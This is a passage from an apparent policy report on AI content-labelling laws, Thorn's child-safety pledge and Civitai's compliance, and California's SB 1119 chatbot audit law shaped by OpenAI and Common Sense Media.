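Parts of these promises became legally enforceable on 2 August 2026, when California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect.

| Who must act | California | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI generators | From 2 August 2026, add a hidden mark and offer a free public detector, if the generator has more than 1 million monthly users | Make output machine-readable as AI-generated, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
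| Large online platforms | From 1 January 2027, detect provenance data, show users what it contains, and not knowingly strip it | No separate duty to read or display marks |
| Makers of cameras and phones | From 1 January 2028, offer a hidden record of a picture's origin on new devices | No such duty |

Article 50 also requires businesses and professionals who publish AI content to label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has properly reviewed. People using AI for purely personal purposes are exempt (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*).

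Neither law requires generators to visibly label everything they produce. In California, the visible mark appears only if the user chooses it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). IP STARS notes that the EU's marking rule does not expressly require the mark to be perceptible to people. A hidden mark helps ordinary viewers only if someone reads it and shows them the result, so California's rules for platforms may matter more than the rules for generators.

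Those platform rules closely fit the failures of 2025 and 2026. A covered platform will have to look for *any* provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. On a plain reading, it could no longer choose between C2PA records and IPTC tags. The ban on stripping addresses what the Post found on all eight platforms, but it applies only where a platform strips data "knowingly" and could feasibly avoid doing so. That gives defendants some room, although a company will struggle to claim it didn't know after a newspaper has published the result. The bill originally went further, but amendments in September 2025 removed several of the duties on platforms (California Legislature, 2025).

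California's penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue, and they recover their legal costs if they win. In the EU, the maximum is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but here national authorities do most of the enforcing. A company the size of Meta could easily absorb the Californian sum, but 3% of its turnover would be a significant loss.

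The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the section for providers by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code, so signing has a practical effect that joining C2PA does not.

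In the first test of compliance after the laws took effect, Indicator and WITNESS checked thirteen companies for the public detectors that California now requires. All thirteen, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok, had enough users for the Californian law to apply. Seven appeared to have no dedicated detector, apparently in breach of the law. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. This should be easier than labelling other companies' content, since each company chooses its own mark. According to the Post, OpenAI had a detector for Sora videos in 2025 that it described as highly accurate but kept for internal use.

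The EU position was less clear-cut in August. Only the code's signatories had agreed to build a detector. Providers of older systems also had until 2 December to make their output detectable (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

Platforms are changing their rules before California's January deadline. X is testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Meta already required users to disclose realistic AI video and audio. It is extending the rule to images and will stop recommending realistic AI content that lacks a label, according to the Hong Kong news report *Meta更新Instagram及Facebook AI生成內容標籤方法 助大眾更容易識別AI內容* (am730). Instagram will also prompt creators before they post a file in which it detects an industry-standard AI signal.

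Meta's new rule gives users a reason to be honest, which metadata alone cannot do. It also continues a pattern Mantzarlis noticed in 2025, when platforms accepted low detection rates and left disclosure to the people who post. Yet OpenAI's images already had machine-readable marks in March, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled them without asking users.

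## Child safety principles endorsed by Thorn

Promises to stop AI from producing sexual images of children are harder to test than promises to label AI images. Journalists could test labeling by making AI images and posting them, but making a sexual image of a child can itself be a crime. In April 2024, the nonprofits All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, launched a pledge called Safety by Design. Ten companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July.

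### What the companies promised

The pledge contains nine promises, three for each stage of an AI model's life. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report, gives the full wording (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025).

Companies promised that, when developing a model, they would remove sexual images of children from the training data and report them to the authorities. They also promised to address the risk that a model trained on both adult pornography and innocent pictures of children could combine the two. They would test what their models could produce "within the bounds of law", and develop reliable ways to identify AI-made images and videos. Police need this because realistic fakes make it harder to find real children in danger.

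Companies promised that when they released a model, they would block abusive requests and let users report problems. They would assess their own models before hosting them and minimize their hosting of other developers' models that generate abuse imagery. They would also "endeavor" to publish child safety information about each model.

The companies promised that, after release, they would clear their platforms and search results of "nudify" services and models built to make abuse imagery, invest in research, and keep abuse material off their platforms in general.

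Signatories also agreed to report on their progress. The two nonprofits recommended reporting every three months, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to that schedule, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). The rest agreed to report once a year.

### How Thorn collects the reports

A company could answer a survey, sometimes followed by an interview, or send Thorn a link to a report it had already published. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only sent links. Anthropic and Google did both, and the other six answered the survey.

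Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn compare their answers with their promises and publish the gaps under the heading "Not Yet Implemented". Only four of the eleven have such lists: Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. Readers can learn that Invoke did not scan users' uploads for known abuse images, but they have no similar list for Google, Meta or OpenAI. So the companies that accepted more scrutiny look worse than the others. The lists are also limited because Thorn relied on each company's own account.

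Portnoff and Simpson acknowledge that Thorn "has not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" the information. One of Civitai's figures shows why that matters. In October 2024, Civitai reported blocking more than 400 attempts to upload models built to make abuse imagery, according to Thorn (2025). The annual report, which runs to April 2025, puts the total since Civitai joined at 380, even though a running total cannot fall. Civitai may have changed its definition or its starting date, but readers cannot tell.

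### What Civitai had and had not done

Civitai is a website where people share image models they have made. Many of these are LoRAs, small add-on files that let an existing model generate images of a new subject, such as a particular person. The site had about 3 million registered users by November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). Civitai trains no models itself, so its most important child safety promise is the one about hosting models made by others.

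Civitai told Thorn that in its first year it had detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child exploitation, removed 258 models built to make abuse imagery and banned 21,842 accounts for various violations. It said moderation tools took up about a quarter of its development time.

Because Civitai reported every few months, it is possible to see which gaps it closed.

| Gap that Thorn listed in July 2024 | Position in April 2025, by Civitai's account |
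|---|---|
| Checking generated images | Scans them with in-house tools that are 75% to 80% accurate |
| Recording the origin of generated images | Adds metadata, which is easy to strip |
| Dealing with nudify tools | Bans them, with periodic manual checks |
| Comparing uploads with verified lists of known abuse images | Not done |
| Testing new models before hosting them | Not done |
| Testing models already on the site | Not done, apart from early research |
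| Adding child safety information to each model's page | Not done |

In October 2024 Civitai reported no progress since July and cited other priorities. It made most of its improvements after that.

Some of the remaining gaps are serious. Civitai still hosted an older open model that researchers had confirmed could produce abuse imagery, along with many variants of it. Thorn had identified it as the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web forums. Civitai had tested a fix on a single series of models. It said that it lacked the hardware to test everything on the site and that no automated tool existed to do it, which is plausible for a site with so many models. It was seeking a licence for software from Microsoft, a fellow signatory, to match uploads against verified lists. Adding a child safety section to a model's page needs no new technology, but Civitai said it was still looking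 for the best format.

### What outsiders found on the site

Most of the independent evidence on deepfakes at Civitai concerns adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Of the 2,083 deepfake models the study examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Many models were apparently meant for sexual images, and the study found no sign that the people depicted had consented. This is strong evidence of harm, but Civitai's promises to Thorn cover only children, so it doesn't show that Civitai broke them.

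The study is favourable to Civitai on child safety. The researchers found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, and judged that Civitai was enforcing its ban on them well. However, they examined only names, tags and descriptions, and anyone who builds such a model has good reason to disguise it. They also cited Civitai's unaudited statement, from a progress update, that it had blocked 400 uploads. That figure later shrank to 380.

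Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 requests in which Civitai users offered payment for particular images or models. They confirmed that 323 asked for deepfakes of real people, mostly celebrities, and 289 of those targeted women. Only 24 were sexually explicit. Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but the requests continued. The site was also supposed to display a notice on such requests limiting them to non-sexual images, but 42% of the explicit ones lacked it. This evidence also falls outside the pledge. It does show that Civitai could adopt a rule and then enforce it poorly, although the site may police child abuse imagery more strictly because the legal risk is much greater.

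Some press evidence concerns children, but it predates the pledge. In December 2023, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that executives at OctoML, the company generating images for Civitai, had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Its reporters also saw prompts from Civitai users who were trying to make such material. Both companies introduced new safeguards after the investigation.

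Civitai signed the pledge about four months later. Unlike Google and OpenAI, it volunteered to issue quarterly reports and publish a list of its failures. A company that wanted only to deflect criticism would be unlikely to do that, even though Civitai's signing looks like adverse selection.

### What happened when the card processor left

In spring 2025, Civitai began to change its rules quickly under pressure from its payment processors. It first banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

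Civitai lost its card processor despite these changes. On 20 May, it announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop serving it that Friday. The processor left a day early, and the same day Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones and those of people who weren't famous. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be complete within the week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against non-consensual intimate images that President Trump had just signed. The new laws probably contributed to the decision, but the payment companies set the deadline.

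The processor's motive is less clear. LA Weekly attributes its departure to discomfort with AI-generated explicit content, while Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* attributes it to Civitai's problem with non-consensual content. If LA Weekly is right, the processor was avoiding pornography in general, and protecting people who had not consented was a side effect. Payment companies had also been inconsistent. 404 Media had earlier reported that Stripe was processing Civitai's payments despite its ban on adult content.

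Commercial pressure got Civitai to ban models of real people within days, after years of reporting on deepfakes had failed to. The pledge never covered deepfakes of adults, so this is not quite a case of payment companies succeeding where it failed. Their reported demands were about explicit content and real people, not the child safety tasks left on Thorn's list. The ban does protect real children from having models made of them, but Civitai already prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors. Payment companies can evidently force changes, but nobody seems to have persuaded them to push for the ones Civitai had promised Thorn.

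Payment processors also pressured Tensor.Art, a similar site that had signed no pledge, into "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A supplier can have a similar effect. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that, to comply, it was withdrawing Stability's core models from its own image generator, a day before the new terms took effect. Both companies had signed the Thorn pledge, but Civitai acted because of Stability's terms of use.

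Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. 404 Media found that users organised an archive and moved about 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face. Requests for deepfakes were still visible on Civitai in February 2026, according to Biometric Update, which cited MIT Technology Review.

### Testing without making illegal images

Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create child abuse imagery, even to test a safety system. This limits how aggressively any company can test its own model. Google said that, within legal limits, it had written more than 19,000 test prompts and used them to evaluate over 700,000 responses in 2024. An outside auditor would face the same legal risk. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, calls for partnerships between companies and governments so that testing can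 be lawful and safe.

Researchers have found some ways around the problem. In July 2026 a team announced a method of testing a model for harmful capabilities without generating any output, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The European nonprofit AI Forensics used two other approaches on Hugging Face, which has not signed the pledge. It asked nine popular image-editing models to undress a woman in a picture, and seven complied. It also set up fake editing tools that recorded requests but produced no images, so they measured demand rather than what a model would produce. The tools received more than 1,000 prompts in a week, 73% of them sexual. Nearly 7% of the sexual deepfake requests involved children, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*.

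Much of the pledge can be checked without testing a model. Anyone can see whether a model's page has a child safety section. Portnoff and Simpson note that searching Civitai for an obviously abusive phrase brought up no warning, a check that requires no special access. An auditor inside the company could confirm whether it compares uploads with lists of known abuse images. The law is a good reason why outsiders have not fully tested what the models can produce, but it does not explain why nobody audited the rest of the pledge.

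### Thorn's case for the pledge

Thorn describes its reports as one part of a strategy that also includes technical standards and advice to lawmakers, and does not present them as audits. The reports are meant to inform the public and create pressure where necessary, while standards would make outside audits possible. In September 2025, a working group that Thorn helped set up at IEEE, a standards body, voted to put a draft child safety standard to a ballot. Thorn also contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and says its input helped secure a requirement that companies document how they remove abuse imagery from training data. In a 2026 checklist, Thorn tells AI companies to "enable independent safety audits".

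This sequence is reasonable because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. A list of nine promises, with reports on where companies struggle, could help produce one. But companies have received credit for the pledge since April 2024, and the audits have not yet happened.

Thorn also argues that the pledge has already worked. It reports that in the first year companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to make abuse imagery, and showed users millions of warnings. Much of this could come from Civitai alone, which counted 338,292 prompts, 258 models and nearly 1.7 million warnings. The companies also differed in what they reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material. Invoke sent a report for each of the 3,302 abusive prompts it detected.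 Civitai detected about a hundred times as many prompts but, from its image generator, reported only the 191 images that its reviewers confirmed as abuse material.

If the companies reported these numbers accurately, some safeguards were operating. But the numbers don't show how many attempts succeeded or what the companies would have done without the pledge. Thorn would need to know both to support its conclusion that Safety by Design "is effective."

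### The five questions

Some of the promises are easier to check than others. The promise to test new models before hosting them is specific enough that it was clear Civitai had not done so. But for identifying AI images, companies promised to deploy solutions "such as considering incorporating" watermarks, which a company could arguably satisfy by discussing watermarks without adding them.

The companies hold nearly all the evidence and decide how much to share. Mistral AI, for example, declined to disclose how accurate its filters were.

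Thorn comes closest to acting as a checker, but it examines only what a company tells it. It also supplies detection software to OpenAI, one of the companies whose progress it reports. The annual report discloses this relationship, and there is no evidence that the relationship influenced what Thorn wrote. Still, an auditor in that position would have to show that it had remained independent.

The pledge's strongest point is its public reporting. Thorn publicly named the promises that four companies had not kept, whereas the White House Accord sends its auditors' findings to company boards. But Thorn does not grade the companies, while Common Sense Media does grade AI products. Thorn's reporting may also be weakening. Every signatory originally agreed to report, but Thorn now describes annual reports as being for companies "who choose to participate". The first annual report came out in October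 2025, six months after the period it covered, and Thorn does not appear to have published a second by early December 2026. Companies can also invoke the principles without reporting to Thorn. In May 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) stated that the approach of Runway, a video-generation company that is not among the eleven, "closely aligns" with the principles.

The pledge sets no penalty for failure. When Civitai reported no progress in October 2024, Thorn published this and Civitai remained a signatory. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has more power. In September 2025 it took enforcement action against a provider of nudify services that had advertised "schoolgirl" images, and by November the provider had blocked Australian users. Hugging Face also took steps to comply with Australian law after eSafety warned it that people were misusing models on its site,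 according to Medianet (2025). AI Forensics found the image-editing models there eight months later, so compliance with legal duties also needs continued monitoring.

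## OpenAI and Common Sense Media, from partnership to audit law

Thorn's pledge has not yet led to an independent audit of any company that signed it, but OpenAI's partnership with another nonprofit, Common Sense Media, was followed by a law that requires audits. Common Sense, best known for advising parents on entertainment and technology, began working with OpenAI in January 2024. In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Between those dates, the two organisations took opposite sides on a bill, proposed rival laws to voters, and then merged their proposals into one that other child safety groups condemned.

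### From teaching materials to rival ballot measures

Under their modest 2024 partnership, OpenAI and Common Sense Media planned to write AI guidelines and teaching materials for parents, educators and young people. They would also offer "family-friendly" GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) based on Common Sense's ratings, according to Kelly in *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*. OpenAI gained an association with a name that parents trust, and Common Sense gained a say in how families used ChatGPT. The announced plans included no outside check on whether ChatGPT was safe for children.

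Common Sense went on to seek much tougher rules, sponsoring AB 1064 in 2025, a California bill to stop companies from offering children any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. California law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that can include general products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, as did other industry groups, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

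Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of chatbots. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, which required chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. In his veto message, Newsom also promised to work with legislators on another bill the next year.

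Common Sense then filed a ballot measure that October. In California, a proposed law goes to voters if its supporters collect enough signatures. In December OpenAI filed a competing measure that largely repeated SB 243. Under both measures, whichever won more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled Common Sense's even if voters approved both. CalMatters reported that critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative.

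On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced that they had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text, and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called it "the strongest measure of its kind in the United States". On 4 February eight child safety and technology groups sent legislators a long list of objections. The partners put the measure on hold that month. In March more than two dozen groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure completely. They wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules", according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter.

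Legislators wrote their own version. Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243, introduced SB 1119, and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks carried a parallel bill. The Senate first passed SB 1119 39–0. The legislature gave final approval on 31 August, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. Known as Adam's Law, it is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide in April 2025 and are suing OpenAI. His mother spoke at the signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*. OpenAI publicly supported the law.

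### What Common Sense gave up in the merger

The merged version dropped two bans from Common Sense's original measure. One would have kept smartphones out of schools. The other would have stopped children from using any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk, a ban close to the core of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The merged measure also removed much of the original's enforcement. The original allowed the state to seek $25,000 for each violation, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office. The merged measure lowered the ordinary maximum to $1,000 and allowed $10,000 for wilful misconduct or for giving the state false information. The original also let harmed children sue for breaches of its rules, with fixed damages of $5,000 per violation, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Under the merged measure, only the Attorney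 General could enforce the new duties.

The requirement for independent audits survived and was probably Common Sense's contribution, since its original measure included one and OpenAI's largely repeated a law that did not. The state would no longer certify the auditors, but the Attorney General would write rules on their independence and methods. Common Sense also avoided a campaign against a much richer opponent. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure that exempted them from a state employment law.

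The merged measure was weaker than the announcement suggested, which was that it would prevent AI systems from "simulating romantic relationships" with children. The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), covered romantic role-play only if it involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with the child's real relationships. A chatbot could have played a 13-year-old's boyfriend if it avoided all three. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating any romantic interest in a child.

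### The merged measure and SB 1119 compared

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law as enacted, which makes a clause-by-clause comparison possible.

| | Merged measure, January 2026 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms a company must assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, illegal discrimination |
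| How often auditors examine a chatbot | Every year | By 2029, then every two years, and before any major change that raises the risk to children |
| Companies exempt from audits because of size | None | Those with revenue under $500 million, until 2032 |
| What the auditor must do | Test the chatbot's actual output, among other things | Assess policies and internal controls, and document the testing of safeguards |
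| Who gets the full report | The Attorney General, in confidence | The company; the Attorney General can request it "for cause", in confidence |
| What the public gets | A high-level summary in a public registry | A high-level summary on the company's website |
| Who can enforce the new duties | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, other public prosecutors and, for most safety duties, harmed children or their parents |
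| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Votes needed to amend it | Two-thirds of each house | A simple majority |

The law is stronger on harm than the merged measure. The measure's risk assessments relied on a definition of harm that would have excluded a chatbot driving a child into severe depression without physical injury. A company could therefore have completed its annual assessment without examining emotional harm in general, although the measure separately required companies to address "inappropriate emotional dependence" and content that promoted eating disorders.

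SB 1119 also has stronger penalties, because they are based on the number of children affected. Suppose a company negligently leaves out a safeguard and 10,000 children are affected. The maximum penalty under SB 1119 is $50 million. Under the merged measure, it would have been $10 million if a court treated each child as a separate violation, or $1,000 if it treated the missing safeguard as a single violation.

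A child also gains the right to claim damages for actual harm suffered because a company broke the rules on crisis protocols, default settings or prohibited chatbot behaviour, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The merged measure left families to sue individually under other laws. The groups that wrote to legislators in February read the measure's wording as protecting companies from class actions (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). Neither version lets a family sue because a company skipped its audit.

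SB 1119's audit requirements are weaker than the merged measure's. The merged measure required the Attorney General to make auditors test "actual system outputs using controlled test accounts". SB 1119 defines a child safety audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems". The auditor's report must document the testing of each safeguard, but the auditor need not talk to the chatbot. Responsible Care's outside certifiers likewise checked management systems rather than emissions. An SB 1119 audit should still be worth more than a self-report, because the auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for the job and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements.

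The Attorney General also learns less. Within 30 business days of receiving the audit, the company sends a summary and an officer's statement that the summary is accurate. The law expressly exempts that statement from penalty of perjury. The Attorney General needs cause to get the full report, but the report itself is the document most likely to provide it. The summary must cover departures from the law, so an honest one could prompt a request for the full report. The company may redact trade secrets before handing the report over.

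SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. One version sets independence rules for auditors and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other, which applies if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, omits both requirements. Mondaq reports that Newsom also signed a law that week creating a registry of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the businesses they audit. If that law is AB 1405, as seems likely, it will supply the independence rules, but auditors will not have to certify their SB 1119 reports under penalty of perjury unless another rule requires it.

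Some criticisms of the merged measure went too far. Bennett and colleagues wrote that the public could not see the audits and that the Attorney General could not identify dangerous companies. The full reports were secret, but the measure required a summary of each one in a public registry. The groups also argued that ChatGPT might be exempt as a commercial product, although the exemption covered only systems "used solely for commercial use by business entities". Padilla objected that the measure would write chatbot rules into the state constitution, but it was an ordinary statute, as the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) shows. Padilla's underlying worry about changing the rules later was sound, because legislators would have needed two-thirds of each house to amend the measure and could have made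 only changes that furthered its purposes.

### How the audits got weaker over the summer

SB 1119 was stricter in July than in its final version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a July version with annual audits, full reports to the Attorney General, state rules for auditors and punitive damages. The bill no longer contained any of these provisions by the final vote at the end of August.

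Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI worked with the bill's authors and that the talks sometimes became heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic argued that the bill should not apply to it because it does not allow users under 18. It largely succeeded, although companies in its position must still either determine users' ages or treat every user as a child, and must explain publicly how they do so.

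OpenAI's influence is easiest to see in the rules on memory. The July version of the bill would have required a child's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The final law drops that requirement but still turns off memory of past conversations by default, with exceptions for users aged 16 and over. In a letter supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory".

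Nobody has shown who weakened the audits. Forlini's source would not say which points were most contentious. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill as too burdensome, so industry pressure is a natural explanation. But Oakland Privacy, a group outside the industry that wanted other changes before it would support the bill, had also recommended the longer interval of two years between audits. The Attorney General's loss of automatic access to the reports is harder to explain except as a concession to companies.

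### Did the partnership lend OpenAI credibility for weaker rules?

OpenAI was open about wanting Common Sense's credibility. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told KQED that the nonprofit had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". At the time, OpenAI faced several lawsuits over suicides and delusions that plaintiffs linked to ChatGPT. The partnership let OpenAI present itself as a co-author of child protection rules, though these were much weaker than the ones Common Sense had been seeking three months earlier.

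John Bennett, who runs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense for strong laws. He was also puzzled by the tactics. Campaigners usually start with a very strong ballot measure and use it to bargain with the legislature, but Common Sense had made its concessions first, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

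OpenAI kept citing the measure after shelving it. Its August letter to Newsom listed its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" as part of a record of supporting young people's safety. This is a fairly clear example of a company endorsing a measure without taking on any obligations, since the act never bound anyone.

But Common Sense's credibility did not get OpenAI the weaker rules. The other groups did not defer to Common Sense. Bauer-Kahan welcomed the merger and said in the same statement that the legislature's role "remains unchanged". The final law goes further than the merged measure on harm, penalties and the right to sue, three of the main subjects of the February letter.

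### Or did it help put audits into law?

The best evidence that the partnership mattered is in the text of SB 1119. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill sought "to build on the framework proposed in the initiative", and some of the wording is nearly identical. The bill and the initiative both define a child safety policy as "a public-facing document describing protective measures taken by" the company to reduce the risks it has identified. Both also require "timely in-service support" for a child who expresses suicidal thoughts.

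OpenAI's position changed too. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later, it told him that it strongly supported SB 1119, including the requirement for independent audits. It had endorsed annual audits that January, so it would have been hard for it to call audits every two years unreasonable.

There are other explanations for the change. Forlini describes a general shift in OpenAI's strategy, from trying to stop state laws to trying to shape them. Before the partnership's measure, Common Sense had also proposed audits in October 2025, and 42 state attorneys general had asked AI companies in December to accept independent audits that regulators could review. The partnership's contribution was to get OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, to endorse audits publicly before legislators wrote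 them into a bill.

Other pressures better explain why there was a bill at all. Newsom promised one in October 2025, three months before the merger. By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and the Raine case gave the law its name. The threat of a ballot vote may have helped at first. As *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) explains, California lets the backers of a measure withdraw it before the election so that they can make a deal with legislators. But the partners had shelved theirs two months before SB 1119's first committee hearings in April, so the threat had faded by the time the real bargaining began.

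It is less certain why they shelved it. The February letter came shortly before the decision and may have contributed to it. The March letter came too late to have caused the decision, but it kept up the pressure not to revive the measure.

| Step | Most likely influence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new chatbot bill in 2026 | Newsom's promise after the veto, and the lawsuits | Strong: the promise came before the merger |
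| The bill's basic structure and some of its wording | The partnership's measure | Strong: the committee acknowledged it and the texts match |
| OpenAI's support for audits | The partnership, and OpenAI's new approach to state laws | Moderate: the two are hard to separate |
| Wider definition of harm, right to sue | Outside groups | Moderate: they match the February objections |
| Less frequent audits, less access for the Attorney General | Unknown, perhaps the companies | Weak: the negotiations were private |

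This evidence suggests that the partnership helped get audits into law and that its critics helped strengthen the rest of that law. The audit requirement, however, ended up weaker than the one in the measure OpenAI had endorsed. OpenAI nonetheless called SB 1119's protections robust, and its letter did not ask for the annual audits to be restored.

Most of the safety duties begin on 1 July 2027, but a chatbot already on the market may not face its first audit until the end of 2028, nearly three years after OpenAI and Common Sense announced that they wanted annual audits.

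### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense has also started testing AI on a larger scale. On 5 May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which will set standards for children's AI, test products against them and publish the results. Common Sense compares the institute to the independent crash tests that help buyers judge how safe a car is. The institute's budget is $20 million a year, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

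Some of that money comes from companies whose products the institute will test. The funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and a larger number of philanthropists. Common Sense Media (2026) says that the institute has "complete editorial independence over published results", and that its board of advisers excludes current employees and affiliates of funders. The announcement names the funders but not how much each one gives, so outsiders cannot judge how much funding the institute would lose if a company left.

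Bruce Reed, Common Sense's head of AI, told Hendrix that companies have no say in the tests or in what the institute publishes. He also pointed to two decades of ratings that have annoyed the companies involved. Reed had helped secure the voluntary AI commitments of 2023 as an official in the Biden White House.

| Product | Common Sense's rating | Does the developer or its foundation fund the institute? |
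|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | High risk | Yes |
| Claude | Moderate risk | Yes |
| Google's Gemini for schools | High risk | Not listed |
| Grok | Unacceptable risk | Not listed |

These ratings are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that companies can buy good grades. OpenAI had been a partner since 2024 and still got "high risk". Anthropic did better, but a difference in funding can't easily explain that, since the OpenAI Foundation is also a funder. Still, the funders got better grades on average, and four products are far too few to reveal a subtler bias.

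Common Sense had already published assessments of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when it launched the institute, so they are weak evidence of how it will behave now that it has a $20 million budget to maintain. Its ratings of the funders' next models will be better evidence. If a rating improves, the institute will need to show which test results changed. It plans to publish its tests in a form that others can run, which would let critics check those results.

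A rating also differs from an audit under SB 1119. The institute can publish its findings in full, while the public will see only a summary of an audit. But an auditor has a legal right to a company's internal documents, and the institute's launch announcement mentions no such access. The institute also cannot make a company change a product it rates as unsafe.

From July 2027, SB 1119 requires a company to record in its risk assessment the public benchmarks it consulted and any child safety organisation that helped it develop new tests. OpenAI could use the institute's tests in its assessment while its own foundation helps to pay for them. An auditor could see in the assessment that OpenAI had used those tests, but the law does not require the company to publish the assessment.

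## Certificates paid for by the certified company

SB 1119 will make chatbot companies hire auditors, but many AI companies already pay for outside checks because their customers want them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI risk, and a SOC 2 report covers how it protects customers' data. Unlike most AI pledges, both require an outsider to examine internal evidence, but the company usually chooses and pays that outsider.

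### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

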